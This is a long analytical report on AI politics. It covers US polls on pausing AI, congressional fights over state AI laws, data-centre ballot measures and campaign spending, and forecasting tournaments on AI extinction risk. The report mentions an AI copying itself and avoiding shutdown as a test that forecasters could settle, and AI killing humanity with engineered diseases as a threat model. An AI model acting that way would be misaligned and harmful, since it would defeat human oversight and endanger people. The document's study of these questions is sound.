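In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public that Covid was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists signed an open letter urging health authorities to take airborne spread seriously, but the WHO did not plainly call the virus airborne until the end of 2021. Many infection-control specialists had learned that respiratory diseases spread mainly through droplets that soon fall to the ground, while several of the letter's signatories studied how fine particles hang in the air. Besides delaying the right precautions, the mistake led people to scrub surfaces when opening a window would have protected them better. The episode also fits Hong and Page's argument for diversity, because outsiders with different training saw a solution that the WHO's usual advisers had missed.

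Vaccine developers moved much faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the UK approved a vaccine that December. Researchers had already spent years studying related viruses and developing the mRNA technique, and governments ordered doses before the trials had finished. People also broadly agreed on the goal, and trials could measure success by comparing infections among people who did and did not receive the vaccine, but nobody has an equally clear test of whether a superintelligent system is safe.

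### What governments have changed since

The UK government accepted in its formal response to Hallett that her report exposes several failures (UK Government, 2026). Her 19 recommendations include recruiting SAGE's experts openly and giving parliaments more power to scrutinise emergency measures.

WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. They left the hardest part, an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that result, for later talks. The agreement opens for signature only once members have adopted that annex, and takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it. It gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. The United States stayed out of the final negotiations and left the WHO in January 2026.

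Niplav argues that governments made grand promises to prepare for the next pandemic and then forgot them, but the figures in the post are more mixed. The EU's new health emergency authority was to receive €4.5 billion for 2022–2027, and the sums in the post add up to about €3.6 billion so far. The international Pandemic Fund raised slightly more than its initial pledges of $3 billion, though it needs more. Only the American effort fell far short, with about $770 million of a planned $88.2 billion. As one reader replied, Congress never approved most of that money, so Americans may never have cared about the lesson, rather than forgotten it.

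Underfunding pandemic prevention is the clearest failure of democratic politics in the episode. By the post's estimate, the healthy life lost in the United States alone was worth about $5 trillion. If such a pandemic has a 1% chance of happening each year, preventing it would be worth $50 billion a year. Yet an early Biden administration plan for $65 billion over several years shrank to about $2.7 billion in one bill before Congress, because other programmes had keener supporters. Voters rarely reward politicians for a disaster that did not happen, and they would find a successful AI policy just as hard to notice.

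### Where the comparison breaks down

Covid was a new disease, but epidemiologists had centuries of outbreaks to learn from, and once people were dying nobody needed a theory to recognise the threat. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on that scale, so governments would have to act on arguments and laboratory tests, which are easier to dispute than full hospitals. Niplav notes that there are regular natural warnings about pandemics, but there might be just one about AI. The failures of 2020 are more worrying because Covid was an easier test for institutions than AI would be.

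A campaign against AI precautions would also have much richer backers than any campaign against Covid-19 precautions had in 2020. Pubs and airlines lobbied to stay open, but no company made its money by spreading the virus, and no country was competing with rivals to acquire it. AI companies profit from the technology that may be dangerous, and governments want its military and economic benefits.

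However, a pause on the most advanced AI might be easier to enforce than Covid restrictions were. Stopping the virus meant changing the daily lives of billions of people, which did great harm to children and the poor. An AI pause would at first affect a few companies and their data centres, and most people would lose only benefits they do not yet have. But a government would have to act before the danger was as obvious as Covid was by mid-March 2020.

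## American voters, Congress and superintelligence, 2025–2026

Americans became worried about AI without an AI disaster on the scale of Covid-19. By September 2026 most adults thought the technology was developing too fast, and in November they elected a Congress whose new majority had often campaigned against the AI industry. These two years are the largest test so far of how mass opinion and elected institutions deal with advanced AI. Most voters agreed on the direction policy should take, but very little of what they wanted became federal law.

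### What Americans want

The polls of September 2026 followed a burst of warnings about AI. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that current and former Anthropic employees said AI might kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. President Trump refused to slow down and wanted America to lead the race.

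The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. It found that 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Support for a pause or a ban varied more, because the questions differed. Two of the five polls in the table come from the pollsters' own pages, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The other three come from news reports. The Blaze reported on a poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico, Common Dreams reported on one by the progressive firm Data for Progress, and Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported on one by the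 communications firm Bryson Gillette.

| Pollster | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
| Public First | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause development to reduce the risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
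| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| Quinnipiac | Adults, published 30 September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters, late September 2026 | Companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |

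Verasight found 19 points more support for a pause than Public First did a year later, although public worry had hardly declined. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Verasight attributed the idea to "some experts", said the pause would end, and did not mention what people might lose. Public First presented arguments for both stopping and continuing. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), the argument for stopping was that AI is already good enough, and the argument for continuing was that more powerful models would bring significant benefits. Given both arguments, 22% of Americans did not know, and the pause had a clear lead but not a majority.

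Quinnipiac's question is the most informative because it let people choose something milder than a halt. If its options run in order from stopping to speeding up, the median American wants to slow down, since 30% would go further and 23% would not go as far or had no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded, from a separate poll that month, that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. A politician who reads the Data for Progress result as a demand for a permanent ban is therefore probably reading too much into it.

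The Common Ground surveys found even larger majorities for milder measures. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, describes how the group explains each proposal to people before asking for their view. In its national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026, 80% favoured a federal agency to oversee AI and 77% an international treaty "to regulate large-scale AI programs". Between late May and late June it surveyed another 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, and at least 70% supported the treaty in every state and district.

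Those majorities are less surprising because the researchers chose policies on which earlier surveys had already found agreement between the parties. None of the proposals mentions superintelligence. The respondents also came from online panels they had volunteered to join. Some questions by other pollsters have only one attractive answer. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), for example, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

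Americans agree much more about developing AI carefully than about who should be in charge of it. In December 2025, eight in ten voters told Fox News that they preferred careful development to a race with countries like China, but *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found little agreement on who should regulate it. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. One survey cited in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) found more trust in independent experts than in the federal government or the industry.

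### What people know, and how firm their answers are

Most of these polls measured people's opinions about AI rather than their knowledge of it. The limited evidence suggests large gaps in knowledge. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that in April 2025, 54% of adults said they did not know enough to say whether AI's developers represented people like them. A year later, nearly half of Americans aged 45 and over told YouGov (2026) that AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, though the answer depends heavily on the task.

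A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, found that few Americans thought AI as good as human experts would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Nobody knows how fast that step would be, and OpenAI has suggested that the whole field might have to slow down at about that point. Voters who assume the step will be slow have less reason to insist on rules now.

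Overall opinion was steadier than this ignorance might suggest. In September 2026, 53% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March despite the warnings about extinction in between. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked the same questions in late winter and early summer, and found support for regulation at 65% and then 68%. Some individuals may have changed their minds in opposite directions, but such steady totals make it unlikely that the public was just reacting to the latest headline.

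Individual answers look less firm. YouGov gave people five statements about AI, some supportive and some critical, and majorities agreed with most of them. Opposition to the pace of AI is also much more common than opposition to AI itself. When Blue Rose Research (2026) polled 6,594 people in March, 57% thought AI was advancing too fast, but slightly more people were optimistic than pessimistic about its future. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that about half of Americans rejected the idea that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

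The Argument, a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Although 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and only 2% did both. In Politico's September poll, 17% of Americans said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

People who really expected to die would presumably care more about it than about the price of petrol. One explanation is that respondents face no consequences for an alarming answer, just as voters face almost none for a false belief. Another is that people feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who feared for his job, mentioned the film *Terminator* in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) and added, "I really don't have anything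 I can do to control it". If he is typical, people can rank the issue low and still sincerely fear it, but politicians have little reason to act on a fear that does not affect votes.

### Congress and the states' AI laws

The first big fight in Congress was over who may regulate AI. A 2025 budget bill would have banned states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI*, 2026). The vote left states free to enforce these laws, which now provide most US regulation of AI and include California's SB 53. It also matched the available polling. The conservative Institute for Family Studies (2026) polled voters in June, September and November 2025 and found overwhelming opposition in both parties to overriding the states.

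The administration kept trying to curb state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered "onerous". Schneier wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order defied the will of voters in Republican and Democratic states alike. In March 2026 the White House published a national framework that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, focused on preemption, the power of federal law to override state law.

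An executive order can pressure states but cannot repeal their laws, and Congress has not overridden those laws either. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, expected a stalemate before the midterms because Democrats would refuse a bill that broadly overrode the states and Trump was unlikely to sign one that left state laws in place.

The obstacles that stop Congress from regulating AI have also protected the states' regulations. That is some comfort to people who want stricter rules, but a state can regulate only companies that do business there, and no state can negotiate a treaty with China.

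### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026 went much further. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and halt development of "advanced" AI until a new federal body had set safety rules. Common Dreams describes the banned systems as ones that surpass human cognition and can resist attempts to shut them down. The sponsors' summary uses a lower threshold: systems that match people across a broad range of tasks.

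The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That depends on how a court read "match" and "broad range", but the objection is serious. Current models already write software, summarise legal documents and answer medical questions at a professional standard, so a prosecutor would need only a slightly broad reading of those terms to cover them.

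The bill's 68% support in the Data for Progress poll does not answer this objection, because the pollster asked about a ban on superintelligence, which voters probably did not take to mean the assistants on their phones. The sponsors could fix much of the problem by redrafting. In November, according to Reason, Casar said a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That version addresses the danger more directly, although someone would still have to decide how much AI help human researchers may use.

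### Data centres on the ballot

Voters could not vote on superintelligence in November 2026, but dozens of towns voted on the data centres that AI needs. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that 44 measures were approved and that restrictions were defeated only in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 measures, with the same exception.

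Ohio had 21 ballot measures on data centres. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that 80% of voters in Trenton chose to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, and 87% in Perry backed restrictions. In Piqua, where the city commission had approved a Meta data centre in November 2025, residents voted two to one to ban any more. They also removed three commissioners, including the mayor, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

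Many of these votes had legal force, such as those that amended a city's charter. This is unusual among the ways Americans have expressed a view on AI, since polls, for example, only inform politicians. But the rules apply only within city limits. Ohio projects that already have permits will largely go ahead, and companies can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), which favours light regulation, cites Google's announced $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

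The votes were also mostly about something other than the dangers of AI. Ohioans complained to WVXU about electricity bills, noise and water. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey that asked 1,000 adults why they opposed or supported local data centres. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, and a general distrust of AI and its makers in 13%. Residents are well placed to judge noise and bills, so these may have been sensible decisions about land and electricity. But they are weak evidence of how the same people would vote on superintelligence, because an AI company could have met most of the complaints by buying quiet, solar-powered data centres in the desert, without making its models any safer.

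### Whether AI decided the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and some of their best-known winners had campaigned against data centres. Sherrod Brown, who called his opponent "the face of data centers", won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor.

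Other questions produced very different results. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1% of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote. Gallup found that voters ranked the subject tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. Both kinds of result can be accurate, because voters asked about one factor at a time in an exit poll can call all of them major. When voters have to rank issues, the cost of living easily ranks first.

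Much of the opposition to data centres did not change how people voted. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. Research published in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographic differences. This is better evidence that the issue changed votes than a raw comparison would be, but people who had already decided to vote Democratic may instead have adopted their candidate's view of data centres.

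A small effect could still have decided a close race. Brown won by 50% to 45.1%, so he would have lost his lead if about 2.5% of Ohio's voters had switched to his opponent. Quite possibly, at least that many chose him because of data centres. The case for a decisive effect is weaker nationally, because voters were angry about prices and corruption, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. AI had at least become an issue on which candidates expected to win votes. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reported earlier in the year that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen faster than any other.

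### What the campaign money bought

The AI industry had hoped to frighten politicians out of regulating it. It worked mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. A rival network, Public First (unrelated to Politico's pollster), backed candidates who wanted stricter rules. It has ties to Anthropic, so both networks had support from the industry.

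Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's law on advanced AI. Weigel (2025) observed in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the attack at first helped Bores because it made an outsider in a crowded race famous. He still lost the 2026 primary. Public First had successes too. It spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survive a challenge from the left.

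Both networks then largely withdrew. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two had put $50.7 million into the primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Industry money had little success in the contested races it did enter. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a super PAC close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million defending a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. Musk, for reasons that extended well beyond AI, spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

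These results fit the differences between primaries and general elections. Advertising can strongly affect a primary because few people vote and most know little about the candidates. In a general election, voters have a party label to guide them, and in 2026 association with the AI industry may have hurt candidates more than its money could help them. But a network that can defeat one sponsor of an AI law in a primary may not need to defeat many more, because other legislators will have noticed the defeat.

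### What the new Congress can enact

Democrats will control the committees of both houses from January 2027, which lets them hold hearings and issue subpoenas on their own. Their House committee leaders have already asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards and independent audits of models before release.

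Passing laws will be much harder. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats also disagree among themselves about whether to license AI companies, make them liable for harm or tax them. The National Law Review considers narrower measures with support in both parties the most likely to pass, such as children's online safety and chip export controls, and does not list a ban on superintelligence among them.

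Most American voters want AI to slow down, but they may get no federal law that slows it during the two years of this Congress. At the rates METR measured, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow 11- to 64-fold in that period. The rules for making law would cause the delay, not the time voters need to form an opinion, so better-informed voters would not shorten it.

Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, argued that the best time to pass legislation is just after the midterms, before the next primaries begin. A large defeat might persuade Republicans to compromise. Evan Swarztrauber, a former federal communications adviser, predicted before the vote that losing the Senate could lead Republicans to support tougher bills, such as one by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would treat AI systems as products.

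### Foresight or vague fear

The public may have seen a danger before its government acted. In a Verasight poll in the summer of 2025, two-thirds of Americans supported a temporary pause, a year before the heads of three leading AI companies agreed on the need for a slower pace. Voters had less information than the companies but also less to gain from ignoring the problem, and their caution will look wise if the danger is real.

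The other reading is that the public's fear is vague and leads to poor law. On this view, respondents who thought of *Terminator* were not predicting anything specific, and a frightened public will accept the first bill proposed. The broad definition in the Sanders and Casar summary is good evidence for this worry, as is the fact that the only binding votes restricted data centers and not the AI systems that run in them. The Cato Institute expects the urge to "do something" about young people's use of chatbots to produce rules that threaten privacy and free expression.

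The first reading has more support on the general question of pace, where people gave consistent answers to several pollsters over more than a year. The second is stronger on the details of legislation, which most people have never thought about. Neither reading settles whether voters are right about extinction, which depends on how future systems behave. But part of a legislature's job is to turn a general wish into a workable rule, so voters are not to blame for the definitions in a senator's bill. Mass opinion cannot show which slowdown people would accept after weighing its drawbacks, but citizens' panels are one way to find out.

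### The dispute over mass campaigning

People who fear extinction from AI disagree about whether to recruit this worried public. For years, many of them preferred to talk quietly to researchers, executives and officials. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* sets out the arguments on both sides. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement because it would have to take up everybody's complaints and might drop the issue of extinction. He thinks safety advocates' main assets are their expert credibility and the public's loose support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both.

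Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the groups that take part will shape the result. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, wants to start with worries about children, jobs and data centres. He thinks people need to be persuaded "that they can make a difference", rather than that superintelligence is bad. That fits The Argument's poll, in which a quarter of voters expected extinction but did not treat AI as a priority.

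The midterms supported both sides. Anger about data centres moved politicians further in a year than a decade of papers on superintelligence, as McCoy would expect. But the measures that passed dealt with electricity and zoning, which is roughly what Leicht feared. The two camps also disagreed about whether to accept federal preemption in exchange for federal safety rules. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* opposed such a bargain, partly because safety advocates would be abandoning allies they will need later.

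Public campaigning also risks encouraging violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and the man police arrested had written about extinction from AI. Transformer argues, however, that decades of climate activism have not produced a comparable wave of attacks on oil executives, and that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence.

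In a February 2026 essay, Gabriel Alfour, who devised the lobbying plan of the British campaign group ControlAI, proposed a more direct approach. He argued that most lawmakers and members of the public had never heard the case about superintelligence because safety advocates were too worried about seeming respectable to make it. ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and more than 100 of them publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, although other experts had warned the group that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction.

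That record is good evidence against the claim that elected politicians cannot take the subject seriously. The group also avoided the trade-off that divides Leicht and McCoy, since it did not have to talk about electricity bills to get lawmakers to listen. But lawmakers who agree to a briefing may be more sympathetic than the rest, and signing a statement carries little risk for them. Voting for a binding law that their own party's leaders oppose will be a harder test.

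## Forecasters and AI specialists who argued about extinction

If voters misjudge AI because they know little about it and gain nothing by learning more, well-informed people who are paid for good judgment should do better. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people predict the future, has tested this twice by asking such people whether AI will destroy humanity. Each time, capable participants argued for weeks or months, and most of the disagreement remained.

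### The 2022 tournament

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other sources of catastrophe. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of forecasting short-range questions about politics and economics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters. The institute then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists for a second debate, after which everyone could revise their forecasts.

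The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they instead paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also accurate about the near future. It is unclear whether they judge the distant future any better.

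The table gives each group's median estimates at the end of the tournament, and in a follow-up survey that fewer people answered.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same, among those who answered the follow-up survey | 0.225% | 2% |
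| Human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 (follow-up survey) | 1% | 6% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Avital Morris, who reviewed the tournament with the institute, writes that the organisers had expected argument to bring the groups closer together. On the questions that divided them most, including extinction, the groups disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that neither side materially changed the other's views.

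Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the specialists' estimate was still six times as high as the forecasters'. Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once.

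The tournament had weaknesses that might explain the stalemate. Only about 30 of the specialists worked on AI. About 42% of all the specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading danger to humanity. About half the specialists dropped out, and those who stayed may have felt more strongly about the subject. Participants argued mainly through written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates.

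### Sceptics and worriers work together

The institute's next study, in April and May 2023, removed several of these obstacles. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two specialists, and a concerned group of eleven specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the members of the concerned group.

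Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to one another and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, not far short of the hundred hours the Cambridge board spent on recombinant DNA, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the arguments hadn't changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

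The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said such a demonstration would influence them. If nobody found these abilities by 2030, the concerned group would worry less. Yet the participants' forecasts implied that answering one of the best cruxes would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

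The figure is so small because a sceptic's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible finding, weighted by how likely she thinks each finding is. If she puts the risk at 0.12% and would raise it to 10% after METR's discovery, she can think that discovery at most 1.2% likely. If she thought it 50% likely, it could raise her estimate to no more than 0.24%. A surprising discovery could therefore bring the groups much closer, but if the sceptics expected it, they would already be more worried than they are.

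The groups agreed on more than a reader would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or widespread misery. They differed greatly over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

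### Why argument changed so little

One explanation is that the two sides started with different worldviews. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot keep disagreeing if they have the same prior beliefs and common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

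Groups that start this far apart can still disagree after seeing a lot of the same evidence. Suppose both see evidence that is three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. By Bayes's rule, someone at 25% should move to 50%, while someone at 0.1% should move only to 0.3%. Moving the second person to 25% would take evidence 333 times as likely in the world headed for catastrophe as in the safe one.

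The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. In the online discussion of Rosenberg and colleagues' results, one reader suggested that this followed from the group's position, since anyone predicting a break with all precedent needs a theory to explain it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. That is a fair warning to the concerned group, but the superforecasters earned their records on questions where precedent is a much better guide.

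Karger and colleagues favour the less flattering explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. Bryan Caplan's account of voters also applies to forecasters, since even a knowledgeable one loses almost nothing by holding a false belief about 2100.

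The same incentives affect sceptics. In the tournament, those who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction. This is weaker evidence for the sceptical side than it might seem, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together. In the adversarial collaboration, one informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

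The participants may also have been right to be stubborn, since a forecaster who distrusts estimates of extinction risk has good reason not to revise them after every clever argument. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the problem to a die with a star on one face and perhaps on three others. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six, and there is no evidence for choosing a particular number in that range. Very small probabilities are even harder to estimate. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower.

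Caution does not fully explain the stalemate, however. Someone who knew how weak the evidence was, and saw equally diligent people give estimates two hundred times higher or lower, would normally become less sure of her own, but few participants moved far enough to suggest that they had. Similar stalemates occur outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had worked with their opponents reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

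### How the forecasts have fared

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, assesses 38 of the shorter-range questions that now have answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

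The specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and members of neither group typically beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The specialists also expected faster progress in green technology, which did not happen. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

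Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them near the bottom 3% of the tournament. This supports the critics of mass opinion, at least for people who answer without briefing or discussion. The median of the participants' forecasts was also much more accurate than a typical individual's, as Condorcet would have hoped. But accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about extinction, so a government cannot use the record to decide which side to trust about 2100.

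*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in an earlier survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. It leaves open whether the researchers were learning from progress or following an old habit of predicting human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters' predictions for 2025 were about right on tests of ability, too low on companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care.

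### The newest expert surveys

Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed one panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders described when they warned that superintelligence was close.

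Even so, the experts expected a great deal of AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. This estimate comes from 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated that one model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

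As AI has improved, the superforecasters have raised their estimates of its impact. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered in summer 2025 and again nine months later, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which more than halved the gap. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it comes this century, is now 2047, three years before the experts'. Watching AI improve probably did more to bring the groups together than months of argument did in 2022, although the panel and the question were different then.

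Expectations about speed also affect estimates of danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. These figures are close to the 2.13% from superforecasters and 12% from AI specialists in 2022, so part of that dispute may have been about how fast AI would advance.

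The wording of these surveys has also caused confusion. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But the panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. After critics pointed out the difference, the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced it.

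### Whose estimate should count

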